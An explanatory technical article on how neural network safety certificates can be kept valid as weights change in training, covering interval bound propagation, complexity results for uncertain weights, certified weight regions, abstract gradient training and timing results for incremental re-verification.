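# Keeping neural network safety certificates valid as weights change during training

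## What a safety certificate proves, and why a weight update can void it

A neural network turns an input into an output using a long list of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a set of examples. Researchers in neural network verification try to prove statements about the resulting function. These statements usually cover infinitely many inputs. For example, one might state that an aircraft collision-avoidance network never reports "no conflict" while another aircraft is within a given range of positions, or that an image classifier keeps its label under every small change to the pixels.

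Tests cannot prove such a statement, because they check only a sample of the possible inputs. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows an example with a handwritten "eight". An automated attack using 200 steps of search, with ten random restarts, found no small change to the image that fooled the network. Exhaustive search then found one that made the network answer "two".

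A proof closes that gap, but only for the exact weights the verifier checked. Most networks' weights soon change, because engineers compress the networks, fine-tune them, repair them on inputs where they failed, or adapt them to another task. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) observe in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* that complete verification tools had to start from scratch after each such change, however slight.

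### Specifications and certificates

These networks alternate affine layers with activation functions. An affine layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds a constant vector. An activation function then acts on each resulting number separately. The most common is the ReLU, max(0, t), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

A specification pairs a set of inputs with a condition on the outputs, and the network meets it if the condition holds for every input in the set. Most verifiers take conditions that are linear in the outputs. A widely used example comes from ACAS Xu, a family of small collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and five possible advisories. In *Certified Continual Learning for Neural Network Regression* (Pham and Sun, 2024), this specification sets a lower and an upper limit on each input and requires that the network never choose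 the first advisory when all inputs are within those limits.

A much smaller network is enough to follow the argument by hand. It has one input x between 0 and 1, and two weights, w and v:

f(x) = v·ReLU(w·x), with the specification f(x) ≤ 1.

With w = 1 and v = 0.8, the output is 0.8x. Its maximum is 0.8, so the specification holds with a slack of 0.2.

A safety certificate is a record of the proof that someone else can check. Pham and Sun define it as a chain of constraints, one per layer. Each constraint, together with the layer's arithmetic, implies the next, and the last implies the specification. In the small network, x lies in [0, 1], so the hidden value ReLU(w·x) lies in [0, 1], so the output lies in [0, 0.8], which is below 1. A checker can test each step separately, without searching for the proof again.

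*Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks* (Gokavarapu, 2025) uses a more algebraic certificate, called a Farkas certificate. The verifier expresses the assumption that a violation exists as linear inequalities, then looks for non-negative multipliers that combine them into a contradiction. Suppose the small network could output y ≥ 1 with its ReLU active. Then x ≤ 1, y − 0.8x ≤ 0 and −y ≤ −1. Multiplying the first inequality by 0.8 and adding the other two gives 0 ≤ −0.2, which is false. The multipliers 0.8, 1 and 1 are the certificate for this case, and the case where the ReLU outputs zero is trivial. Anyone can check the sum in exact arithmetic, which matters because solvers may use rounded floating-point numbers internally.

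Both forms contain the weight values. If a training step moves the weights to w = 1.2 and v = 0.9, the maximum output becomes 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, and the network violates its specification at x = 1. The first step in the chain fails because the hidden value now reaches 1.2, and the multipliers no longer cancel.

A network can still meet its specification after its certificate fails. If only w moves to 1.2 and v stays at 0.8, the same link fails, but the maximum output is 0.96 and the network is still safe. Showing that it is safe now requires a new proof.

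### How a verifier finds a proof

Interval bound propagation (IBP) requires the least computation of the methods in wide use. It starts with a lower and an upper limit for every input and passes them through the network layer by layer. Gowal and colleagues describe the affine step using the interval's centre and radius. The centre goes through the layer like an ordinary input, while the radius is multiplied by the absolute values of the weights. An increasing activation function, such as the ReLU, is then applied to both endpoints. IBP takes about as much computation as running the network twice. On the small network with its updated weights, IBP carries [0, 1] to [0, 1.2] and then to [0, 1.08].

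Here the bounds happen to be exact, but in general they are too wide because IBP drops the relations between neurons. For example, g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the absolute value of x, so it never exceeds 1 for x between −1 and 1. IBP bounds each term by 1 and adds the bounds to get an upper bound of 2, because it doesn't account for the fact that the two terms are never positive together.

Branch and bound recovers such facts by splitting the problem. Once every ReLU has a fixed phase, either active (passing its input through) or inactive (outputting zero), the network is a single affine function and easy to check. A network with N ReLUs can have up to 2^N combinations of phases, as *Learning to Split* (2025) notes, so a verifier tries to avoid listing them all:

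1. Compute bounds for the whole problem. If they prove the specification, stop.
2. Otherwise choose a ReLU whose phase is undecided and create two subproblems, one for each phase.
3. Bound each subproblem. Discard it if the bounds prove it safe, stop with a counterexample if a real violating input turns up, and split again if neither happens.

For g, one split is enough. When x is at least 0, the second term vanishes and the output is at most 1, and the case where x is negative is symmetric. Ugare and colleagues give a slightly larger example with four ReLUs. The first lower bound is −7, but the proof needs at least 0. Verification finishes after four splits and nine calls to the bounding routine, whereas a full enumeration would cover sixteen phase combinations. The input range can be split instead, but *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022) calls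 this inefficient when the input has many dimensions.

A verifier is sound if it never declares an unsafe network safe. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. IBP is sound but incomplete, since its bound of 2 for g does not settle the case. Branch and bound over ReLU phases is both sound and complete if it uses sound bounds and an exact check once all phases are fixed. But a complete verifier may need more time than is practical. When testing their image classifiers, Gowal and colleagues gave a complete solver ten minutes per image, then fell back on a looser method, and counted an image as unproved if both failed.

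### Specifications on a closed loop

A controller needs a different kind of specification because its output changes the state of a machine, and that state becomes its next input. Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, calls this arrangement a neural feedback loop and points out that any overestimate of the network's output widens the range of possible inputs at the next step, so the overestimates compound over time. Verification must bound the reachable set, which is every state the system can enter from given starting states. If a set that encloses the reachable set contains no unsafe states, the system is safe for the period the computation covers.

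Two other kinds of certificate avoid tracing the states forward. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) defines both through functions of the state x.

A barrier function h is at most zero on a permitted set that contains all starting states and no unsafe ones. Its rate of change must satisfy dh/dt ≤ −α(h), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Because h is zero on the edge of the set, it cannot increase there, so the system cannot leave.

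A Lyapunov function V works like a measure of energy. It is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. If V never rises along a trajectory, the target is stable; if V falls strictly everywhere except at the target, the system also converges to it.

The small network shows how an update can void these certificates. Let the state x change at the rate −x + f(x), starting somewhere in [0, 1], and let states above 1 be unsafe. With the original weights the rate is −0.2x, and the state decays towards 0. V = x² falls at the rate 0.4x², and h = x − 1 falls at the edge x = 1, so both certificates hold. With the updated weights the rate is +0.08x, so V grows, and a system that starts at x = 1 enters the unsafe region at once. V and h are the same functions as before, but the conditions on their rates of change depend on the controller, which the update changed.

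### Why ordinary training breaks certificates

Training minimises a loss, a single number that measures how badly the outputs fit the data. This loss does not include the safety limit of 1, so reducing it can push the output past that limit. Suppose a new example has x = 1 and a target of 1.08. The squared error is 0.0784 at the original weights and zero at the updated ones, so the updated weights fit the example exactly while violating the limit.

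The usual remedy is to add a penalty for violations. If the penalty is λ times the excess over 1, the best output in this example is 1.08 − λ/2 when λ is below 0.16, which is still a violation, and exactly 1 when λ is 0.16 or more. If the next example has a target of 1.5, λ must be at least 1 to bring the best output down to 1. If the penalty grows with the square of the excess, the best output is above 1 for every finite λ. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) gives the general result that a linear penalty can enforce a constraint exactly at a large enough finite penalty weight, while a quadratic penalty generally does so only as its weight approaches infinity. No choice of penalty weight addresses violations between the sampled points where the penalty is computed. In one of the paper's regression experiments, the penalty fell to zero while such violations persisted.

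Penalties still have uses. *Position* (2025), which argues for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, accepts that a penalty is often the better way to model something we only want to discourage. Its objection applies to requirements that must be met, and a safety specification is one of these.

Gowal and colleagues add a loss term computed from IBP's worst-case outputs, so the term covers every input in a small region around each training image, not just sampled points. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the share of test images without a proof of correct classification fell from 3.67% for the best earlier method to 2.23%, at a perturbation size of 0.1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the share was still 67.96% at the perturbation size they tested. Training with this loss term makes proofs easier to find, but each image still needs its own proof.

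The problem gets worse when the new data look unlike the old. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier learned behaviour when a network trains on something new, and Pham and Sun measured how it affects proved properties. They verified 42 ACAS Xu networks on one specification each, then retrained them on data from a region where a different specification applies. They also trained image classifiers on five classes, proved that small perturbations would not change the labels of 25 test images, then added neurons and retrained on the other five classes. Their tests also included an income classifier built on census data, with ten fairness properties (changing only a person's gender must not change the prediction).

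| Networks | Properties proved before retraining | Kept after ordinary retraining | Kept when 20% of the old data is mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 42 | 37 | 42 |
| MNIST | 25 | 0 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 0 | 4 |
| Census | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Pham and Sun conjecture that the distance between old and new data explains most of the pattern. That seems plausible, though there are only four cases. After ordinary retraining, the MNIST network scored 46.9% on all ten digits, roughly what it would score if it recognised only the five new ones. It therefore probably lost properties because its behaviour changed, not just because the old proofs no longer applied. Mixing in old data helps accuracy more reliably than it helps the certificates, because the old examples seldom fall in the regions the properties describe.

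Another common defence, Elastic Weight Consolidation, penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for the earlier task. As with any penalty, a strong enough reward signal on the new task can outweigh it and degrade safety by any amount (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026, *SafeAdapt*).

### Safe at the end, or safe at every step

Pham and Sun's experiments belong to continual learning, in which a network trains on a sequence of tasks or data distributions and usually cannot go back to all the earlier data. During the pause between tasks, the old network can stay in service while someone checks the new one. Online learning updates the network from examples as they arrive, often while the system is in use, so each new set of weights may take effect before anyone has checked it.

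So it matters whether a guarantee covers only the final network or also the networks produced during training. Suppose training first raises w in the small network from 1 to 1.5 and then lowers v from 0.8 to 0.6. The final maximum is 0.9, so a check at the end passes, but between the two steps the maximum was 1.2, which exceeds the limit. This did no harm if the network was not in use at the time, but it was a real safety violation if the network was steering something.

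This problem is familiar in reinforcement learning, where a policy (the network that chooses actions) improves by acting and collecting rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot that learns quickly by crashing repeatedly. Most theory covers only the final policy, according to *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025). Guarantees for the policies during training are much harder to obtain and typically need extra assumptions, such as a safe starting policy. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that some methods that constrain the policy may even have to violate those constraints to learn a safe one.

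The choice of algorithm affects how safe policies are during training. In simulations in *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a primal-dual method, which adjusts the weight on the constraint as training proceeds, committed significant violations before reaching its final policy with both starting values of that weight. The paper's own method and an older one, constrained policy optimisation, kept policies safe during training, except that when the initial policy was unsafe, both needed some time to reach a safe one, though much less than the primal-dual method did. Safety here means that an estimated constraint value was on the right side of zero, which is good evidence about those runs but weaker than a certificate.

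*Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) formally defines an update procedure as safe if the weights it produces still meet the old specification, whatever new dataset it receives. The dataset can be empty, so the starting weights must already comply. If they do, a procedure that never changes them is safe, so the definition does not require the network to learn. For a sequence of tasks, each update must meet the specifications of all earlier tasks. The paper's specification limits an average over the data, such as an error rate, which is weaker than requiring a condition to hold for every input in a set.

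Researchers have tried three approaches to this problem. Incremental re-verification checks the network again after each update, reusing work from the previous check to reduce computation. A certified weight region is a set of weights that have all been proved safe in advance, which is harder than proving one network safe. Training can then change the weights freely within the region, and projection replaces any proposed weights outside it with the nearest ones inside. Verifier-in-the-loop training runs the verifier during training and uses each round's output to shape the next update.

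## What can be proved about a network whose weights are uncertain

Certifying a region of weights requires a single proof that covers infinitely many networks. Complexity theory, which classifies problems by how quickly the work grows with their size, suggests that this is a harder kind of problem than verifying one network. Some conditions that are quick to check can still guarantee safety over a whole region, but they are incomplete, meaning that they can fail to certify a region that is safe.

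### Verification with fixed weights

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps never exceeds some fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of yes-or-no questions that such algorithms can answer. NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, and co-NP contains those for which every "no" has such a proof.

Deciding whether a ReLU network with fixed weights meets a specification is co-NP-complete when the inputs are described by linear inequalities and the specification sets linear limits on the outputs. If the network violates the specification, a short proof can list which ReLUs are active and name the limit that fails. Solving a linear program (a system of linear inequalities, which computers solve quickly) then finds an input that fits. Nobody knows how to write a comparably short proof for every network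 that meets its specification. "Complete" means that every question in co-NP translates into this one, so a verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would make the whole class easy, which most computer scientists think is impossible.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, points out that this argument depends on the weights being constants, so that unknown values are only multiplied by known numbers. With its ReLU active, the small network from the previous section outputs 0.8x, which is linear in x. If every node passes on its weighted sum unchanged (an identity node), there are no phases to list, and one linear program settles the question, which puts it in P.

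### Verification with uncertain weights

Wurm then lets the weights vary. Let W be a box that gives each weight its own interval, A the set of allowed inputs, and N_θ the network with weights θ. He asks two questions:

- Safety: for every θ in W and every x in A, does the output N_θ(x) lie in a given safe set?
- Fault: is there some θ in W and some x in A for which N_θ(x) lies in a given unsafe set?

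His motivation is hardware problems, such as memory faults and analog chips that store weights imprecisely, but his safety question is the same as asking whether W is a certified weight region.

The complexity class ∃ℝ, the existential theory of the reals, contains the problems that translate into asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. ∀ℝ contains those that translate into asking whether such a system has no real solution. ∃ℝ includes all of NP and is probably larger, since a solution may involve irrational numbers, which can't be written out in full and checked digit by digit. Wurm proves that the safety question is ∀ℝ-complete for ReLU networks. The fault question is ∃ℝ-complete even for networks of identity nodes, for which it is in P when the weights are fixed.

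The cause is multiplication. When w and v are unknown, the small network's output is v·w·x, a product of three unknowns, and a deeper network multiplies more of them. Wurm's proof turns this around and uses a network to encode an arbitrary system of polynomial equations. Earlier work had shown that two kinds of equation are enough, a + b = c and a·b = 1, with each unknown confined to a given interval. The encoding goes as follows:

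1. Fix the network's only input at 1. For each unknown, add an edge from the input whose weight ranges over that unknown's interval. The node at the end of the edge then has the unknown as its value.
2. For each equation a + b = c, add that linear condition to the definition of the unsafe set.
3. For each equation a·b = 1, add a weight q and use it on two edges. One edge multiplies the input by q, so its node shows the value of q, and a linear condition sets this equal to b. The other edge multiplies node a by q, and a linear condition sets the result equal to 1.

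Some choice of weights reaches the unsafe set exactly when the equations have a solution.

The input is fixed in this construction. If the weights were known, running the network once would answer the question, so all the difficulty comes from the weights. Limiting a specification to a finite list of inputs, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do by averaging over examples, therefore does not by itself remove the difficulty.

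Smaller boxes do not help either, because the result still holds when every interval's half-width is at most P^(−c), where P is the number of weights and c is any fixed constant. For a million weights and c = 2, each half-width is at most 10^(−12), far less than an ordinary training step would change a weight.

The proof needs a weight that appears on two edges. Convolutional layers reuse weights like this, but many layers do not. Wurm leaves open the case where every weight has its own edge and interval, which includes the small network, and the case where only one weight is uncertain. The paper is dated 25 September 2026, so other specialists have had little time to check it, though the construction is short enough to follow by hand.

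Many complete verifiers encode a ReLU network as a mixed-integer linear program, in which integer variables represent the phases. If the weights are also variables, the constraints contain products of unknowns and are no longer linear. Wurm shows that no rewriting can restore a mixed-integer linear encoding of reasonable size unless ∃ℝ equals NP. The remaining methods he lists are polynomial optimisation, interval arithmetic with refinement, and branch and bound that splits the weight intervals.

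Finding a safe update may be even harder. Network repair means deciding whether there are weights that make the network meet the specification for all inputs, so it combines "there is" with "for all". Wurm places this problem in ∃∀ℝ, one level above ∃ℝ, when the weights can be any real numbers. If the changed weights must come from a finite grid, he places it in the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, one step above NP and co-NP. These are upper bounds on the difficulty, and he only conjectures that they are exact.

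### Random noise on the weights

Hard cases might depend on delicate coincidences among the weights, which the randomness of training would destroy. Similarly, the simplex method for linear programs is slow on some contrived problems but fast on average after small random changes to them.

*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) considers a network that an adversary chooses and random noise then alters, changing every weight and bias independently. The verifier must decide whether the resulting fixed network satisfies a given property for all inputs. Soltanalian proves that no sound and complete verifier can do this in polynomial time on average for every starting network, unless NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve quickly with a small chance of error. Few computer scientists expect NP to be contained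 in BPP. The result holds for networks with one hidden layer and starting weights between −1 and 1, when the noise has a standard deviation of 2^(−11), or about 0.0005.

The proof encodes a logic puzzle with m clauses as a network. If the best solution leaves u clauses unsatisfied, the network's maximum output is (m − u)/3. An older theorem shows it is hard to tell puzzles with u = 0 from puzzles where u is at least m/10. Soltanalian places the safety limit halfway between the two cases, so the maximum output is always at least m/60 from the limit. The noise shifts the output by an amount that also grows with m, but at this noise level the shift almost always stays below m/60, and the probability that it changes the answer is at most e^(−m/8). A fast verifier for noisy networks could therefore also tell the two kinds of puzzle apart.

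The proof does not cover much larger noise, which would exceed that margin. Soltanalian also states that the theorem does not show that typical trained networks are hard.

The same limit applies to Wurm's results, which concern worst-case networks. Neither paper rules out a complete verifier that works well on the networks people actually train, or a fast, sound method that sometimes fails to reach an answer. Such a failure is tolerable when certifying a weight region, because if the method cannot prove a large box safe, it can try a smaller one.

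### Interval bounds over weights

IBP extends to intervals of weights. Suppose a neuron has inputs x_j between l_j and u_j, weights w_j between a_j and b_j, and a bias between c and d.

1. For each j, compute the four products a_j·l_j, a_j·u_j, b_j·l_j and b_j·u_j. The smallest and largest of them are the exact limits of w_j·x_j.
2. Add the smallest products and c to get a lower bound on the neuron's sum. Add the largest products and d to get an upper bound.
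3. Apply the ReLU to both bounds, as in ordinary IBP.

The resulting interval contains the neuron's value for every permitted combination of weights and inputs, and it becomes an input interval for the next layer.

For whole layers, the centre-and-radius form is more convenient. If W_c and W_r are the centres and radii of the weights, with similar notation for the inputs x and biases b, then

new centre = W_c·x_c + b_c

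new radius = |W_c|·x_r + W_r·|x_c| + W_r·x_r + b_r.

The term |W_c|·x_r is the whole radius when the weights are fixed, and the other terms come from uncertainty in the weights and biases. These formulas can give slightly wider intervals than the four products, but they need only a few matrix multiplications. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, the computation is at most four times that of running the network once. IBP can use far less computation than an exact answer requires because it is allowed to be inconclusive.

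In the small network, let w and v each move by at most r from their original values of 1 and 0.8. For x between 0 and 1, the hidden value is at most 1 + r and the output is at most (1 + r)(0.8 + r). The box is therefore safe when

(1 + r)(0.8 + r) ≤ 1, or r² + 1.8r − 0.2 ≤ 0.

The largest solution is r = (−1.8 + √4.04)/2, or about 0.105. This value must be rounded down, because r = 0.105 gives a maximum output of 1.000025, which violates the specification. With r = 0.1049 the maximum is 0.9998, so every network in the box meets the specification.

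This bound is exact because nothing in the calculation cancels, and the worst case occurs when x, w and v are all at their upper limits. But the box still leaves out many safe networks, because the full safe set for positive weights is w·v ≤ 1, which has a curved edge. The weights w = 1.2 and v = 0.8, already shown to be safe, lie outside the box. A box in which w could rise to 1.25 and v could not rise at all would include them, so the box's shape matters as well as its size.

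The unsafe update from the previous section would set w = 1.2 and v = 0.9. Projecting it onto the box clips w to 1.1049 and leaves v unchanged, so the maximum output becomes 0.994. The training step loses part of its intended change, but the certificate stays valid without another check.

### Why depth makes the bounds loose

Deep networks have smaller safe boxes partly because the verifier is imprecise and partly because the real effect of a weight change can grow as it passes through later layers. For example, in a chain of L weights, all equal to 1, with an input of 1, the output can reach (1 + r)^L if each weight can rise by r. If the output limit is 1.25, then even with a perfect verifier the largest safe r is 0.118 for two layers, 0.0226 for ten and 0.0045 for fifty.

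IBP also adds looseness. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, attribute much of it to the wrapping effect, which occurs even when the activation functions are linear. At each layer, IBP encloses the possible values in an axis-aligned box. If the next layer rotates that box by 45 degrees, the smallest axis-aligned box around the result is √2 times as wide. The next rotation starts from this wider box, so the excess builds up.

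Consider a nine-layer network with two neurons per layer. Only the first layer's weights are uncertain, and each of the other eight layers rotates its input by 45 degrees. Together the rotations make a full circle, so the network's set of possible outputs is the same as the first layer's. IBP widens the interval by a factor of √2 at each rotation, so its final interval is 16 times too wide. If only the last layer's weights were uncertain, and the input were a single known point, no later layers would widen the interval and the bound would be exact.

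This explains a pattern that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues describe in their method. Intervals on early layers widen the output bounds disproportionately, so a certified region tends to allow more movement in the later layers. In a deep enough network, the early layers can become effectively frozen. The guarantee remains valid, but the network can then learn only by adjusting its last few layers.

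*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) measured how tight IBP's bounds are for uncertain inputs. Before training, tightness fell polynomially with a network's width and exponentially with its depth, in both linear and ReLU networks. After training with IBP, tightness fell with depth up to seven layers, then rose, but the paper interprets the rise as a sign of stronger regularisation, and accuracy suffered. Bounds for uncertain weights pass through the same layers, so they should also become looser, with the weight radii adding to the looseness at every layer.

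Tighter methods track some of the dependencies between quantities that boxes ignore. Krukowski and colleagues adapt two older forms of arithmetic that do this, affine and dubleton. Both give precise results when the activations are linear. Splitting the weight box into smaller boxes also tightens the bounds, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of weights split.

### Slack as a budget for updates

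The small network's slack of 0.2 is room for the weights to change, and each update uses some of it or gives some back.

Soltanalian's proof makes this precise with an inequality. For the networks he builds, the output on any input changes by at most a weighted sum of the changes in the individual weights. The coefficient for an output weight is proportional to the largest hidden value it can multiply, and the coefficient for a hidden weight is proportional to the largest output weight that can multiply its effect. He uses the inequality to show that noise leaves a hard question's answer unchanged. Applied to a network already known to be safe, the inequality gives a sufficient condition for safe updates.

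In the small network, let Δw and Δv be the changes in the two weights. The hidden value was at most 1 before the update, so the output rises by at most

|Δv| + |0.8 + Δv|·|Δw|.

If this is no more than 0.2, the updated network is safe. Setting both changes to r gives r + (0.8 + r)r ≤ 0.2, which is again the condition for the symmetric box.

Here is how a series of updates uses the budget:

| Update | w | v | Maximum output | Slack left |
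|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.200 |
| Raise w by 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.880 | 0.120 |
| Raise v by 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.85 | 0.935 | 0.065 |
| Raise v by 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.990 | 0.010 |
| Lower w by 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.100 |

Because w has grown, raising v by 0.05 uses 0.055 of slack here, instead of the 0.05 it would have used at the original weights. A budget that calculated the effect of every change at the original weights and ignored this interaction would be unsound. The last update returns slack because safety depends only on the current weights. Adding up the size of every step would also be sound if each step's effect were bounded correctly, but it would use up the budget sooner, even if training kept moving the weights back and forth around the same point.

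Every row of the table lies inside the box with r = 0.1049, so one certificate covers the whole series. Computing a new certificate at the final weights, w = 1 and v = 0.9, would allow training to continue in a new direction. However, the largest symmetric box around those weights has a half-width of only about 0.051, because the network has less slack there.

For a classifier, the slack at an input is the score of the chosen class minus the score of the runner-up. *Formalizing Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks to Weight Perturbations* (2021) bounds how much this slack can change when one layer's weights vary within a box. The bound accounts for the effect of the change on each later layer, so the formula is simpler for the last layer, which has no activation function after it. Inputs near a decision boundary have almost no slack, so a specification that must hold at all of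 them allows almost no change in the weights.

If the size of each training step is limited, the budget covers a known number of steps. Suppose the learning rate is 0.01 and the training code clips every component of the gradient to between −0.1 and 0.1. Plain gradient descent then moves each weight by at most 0.001 per step. If the small network starts from its original weights, neither weight can leave the box in the first 104 steps, whatever the training data. After that, the network needs another check, or its weights need to be projected back into the box.

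### Bounding the weights that training can reach

The count of 104 steps assumes every step pushes the weights in the same harmful direction. Real training usually moves them less, and a bound that takes the data and the training algorithm into account can be tighter. Abstract gradient training computes such a bound by running the training procedure on intervals of weights.

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, developed the method for cases where part of the training data is in doubt. Someone may have tampered with examples, asked for their removal, or replaced them with others. The method looks for a set of weights that contains the result of training on every dataset these changes allow. If all the weights in that set meet the specification, so does every network the training could have produced. Each training step works as follows:

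1. Start with a box that contains all the weights reachable so far.
2. Bound the network's outputs on the current batch for every weight vector in the box and every allowed version of the data.
3. Bound the gradients in the same way, working backwards through the layers.
4. Multiply the gradient bounds by the learning rate and subtract them from the box by interval arithmetic, which gives the next box.

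The small network shows both the method and its weakness. Suppose it trains on the input x = 1 with squared error and a learning rate of 0.1. Each step's target is uncertain but lies between 0.80 and 0.95. The output starts at 0.8, and each step moves it only part of the way towards the current target, so it can never exceed 0.95. The interval calculation gives the following results:

| Steps | Bounds on w | Bounds on v | Bound on maximum output | Output if every target is 0.95 |
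|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 to 1.024 | 0.800 to 0.830 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 0.992 to 1.049 | 0.790 to 0.861 | 0.903 | 0.885 |
| 3 | 0.974 to 1.078 | 0.768 to 0.896 | 0.965 | 0.909 |
| 4 | 0.944 to 1.114 | 0.733 to 0.939 | 1.046 | 0.924 |

The bounds prove that the first three steps are safe but are inconclusive at the fourth. The real training process corrects itself because, as the weights grow, the output gets closer to the target and the gradient shrinks. Interval arithmetic doesn't track this relationship, so it combines the largest weights with the steepest gradient, even though that gradient occurs only when the output is low.

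Sosnin and colleagues offer two tighter alternatives to boxes. A polytope, a region bounded by flat faces, can represent relations between weights, but it requires solving a set of convex optimisation problems at every step. Mixed-integer constraints can be tighter still, but solving them is NP-hard. Computing the exact reachable set is intractable for all but the simplest models.

The guarantee from Sosnin and colleagues also holds only when the order of the data, the starting weights and settings such as the learning rate and the number of steps are fixed. They say the framework could relax these assumptions, but that this would take more computation and loosen the bounds. *Certification for Differentially Private Prediction in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) proves a similar guarantee when up to k people's records may be added or removed, again with the starting point and settings fixed.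 *Certification-Based Differentially Private Learning* (2026) uses such boxes to limit how much individual records can affect a model's predictions. The method suits privacy and tampering problems because only a small part of the dataset is in doubt.

Certificates are harder to obtain for online learning because nearly all the data are still to come. If new examples can be anything, their gradients can be arbitrarily large, so training must clip each example's gradient. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) requires this clipping when arbitrary examples are added, but needs no change to the training procedure when existing examples are altered by small, bounded amounts.

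In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) let every example in the dataset change, which gives one set of weights that covers all datasets of that size. They use this set, and tighter sets for smaller changes, to bound the gap between a model's performance on its training data and on new data. Their experiments include classifiers trained on the outputs of language models such as Gemma-4-E2B, where training changes only the added classification layers. Smaller clipping limits gave tighter bounds. They warn that longer training and deeper models can make the bounds too loose to be useful, though larger batches help.

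Abstract gradient training bounds the weights that a given training procedure could reach, whereas a certified weight region is derived from the specification and limits the weights that training may reach. To be sound, bounds on reachable weights must err on the large side and a certified region on the small side. Projecting the weights onto a certified region keeps the network safe whatever the data or algorithm, but it may prevent the network from learning what it needs. Abstract gradient training does not restrict learning, but its guarantee covers only the procedure and data changes analysed, and the analysis may be inconclusive.

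The two can be used together. If the reachable set lies inside the certified region, every result of training is safe and projection changes nothing. In the table, this holds for the first three steps, where w stays below 1.1049 and v below 0.9049. From the fourth step on, projection can provide the guarantee instead. Projection might never have to move a weight, since the true output never exceeds 0.95, but the guarantee would no longer depend on the interval bounds.

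## Timing experiments on re-checking an updated network

A weight region proved safe in advance covers only the updates that stay inside it. If an update leaves the region, the new network has to be verified, and an exact check can take minutes. The new network usually behaves much like the old one, so researchers have tried reusing work from the old check. This helps only if the earlier results still hold for the new weights, or if the verifier can confirm them faster than it could verify the new network from scratch.

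### What stays true after an update

A branch-and-bound run produces several kinds of information that a later run could use.

| Saved information | True for the new weights? | Work left to do |
|---|---|---|
| The case splits | Yes, if the architecture is the same | Bound each final subproblem again |
| The order of the splits | It affects only speed | None |
| Bounds on the values at some layer | Only if no weight up to that layer changed | Recalculate from the first changed layer |
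| A proof that certain values at a layer lead to safe outputs | Only if no weight after that layer changed | Prove it again through the later layers |
| Learned conflicts (combinations of ReLU phases that rule out a violation) | Not in general | Prove each one again |

The case splits from the old search remain valid for the new network. The input to a ReLU is either negative or not, whatever the weights, so the final subproblems still cover every allowed input. If the verifier proves all of them for the new network, it has proved the specification. A poor order of splits can slow the verifier down without making its answer wrong.

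The small network f(x) = v·ReLU(w·x) illustrates the two rows about layers. If only v changes, from 0.8 to 0.9, the hidden value still lies between 0 and 1, so the verifier recalculates only the last step and finds that the output is at most 0.9. If only w changes, from 1 to 1.2, the old bound on the hidden value no longer holds. But v is still 0.8, so any hidden value up to 1.25 gives an output of at most 1. The new hidden value is at most 1.2, so the network is safe.

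### Re-checking during gradient descent

Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, re-checked a network after each of a series of real training steps. Their basic verifier uses interval arithmetic and splits the set of inputs into smaller pieces whenever the bounds are inconclusive. Bounding the outputs of all these pieces took up to 99.4% of the running time, so the paper proposes three ways to do less of it:

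- Branch reuse keeps the final pieces from the previous step and bounds the outputs on each, without searching for splits again. If the share of inputs proved falls, the verifier rebuilds the pieces.
- An interval neural network replaces each weight by a small interval around its current value. While training stays inside the intervals, the earlier result holds and no new calculation is necessary. When a weight leaves its interval, the verifier builds another interval network around the current weights, and a separate process can prepare this in the background.
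- Incremental computation applies when only the last layer changes. The verifier stores the bounds on the layer before it and recalculates the final step.

The interval network is a small certified region of weights that moves with training. It uses the interval arithmetic over weights described in the previous section.

The main test used a four-layer network with 100 neurons per hidden layer that predicts a person's next three velocities from the last three. The specification limited the predicted velocities and accelerations. Over 100 consecutive updates with a learning rate of 0.001, no weight changed by more than about 0.0005 in one update, and the intervals were five times as large as the largest change.

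| Layers updated | Method | Average time (seconds) | Share of the input set proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | From scratch | 11.55 | 93.70% |
| All | Branch reuse | 3.90 | 93.67% |
| All | Branch reuse and interval network | 0.43 | 93.14% |
| Last only | From scratch | 11.40 | 94.38% |
| Last only | Branch reuse | 3.94 | 93.69% |
| Last only | Branch reuse and incremental computation | 0.47 | 93.69% |
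| Last only | All three | 0.12 | 93.67% |

When every layer changed, the best combination was about 27 times faster than a fresh check, so a system could check roughly two updates per second. When only the last layer changed, it was about 94 times faster, which would allow roughly eight updates per second.

However, none of these runs produced a complete certificate. Wei and Liu estimated the share proved by sampling random inputs and counting those that fell in a proved piece. About 6% fell outside the proved pieces, even in the runs from scratch. The unproved pieces are probably the hardest ones, so the timings leave out what might be the slowest part of a full proof.

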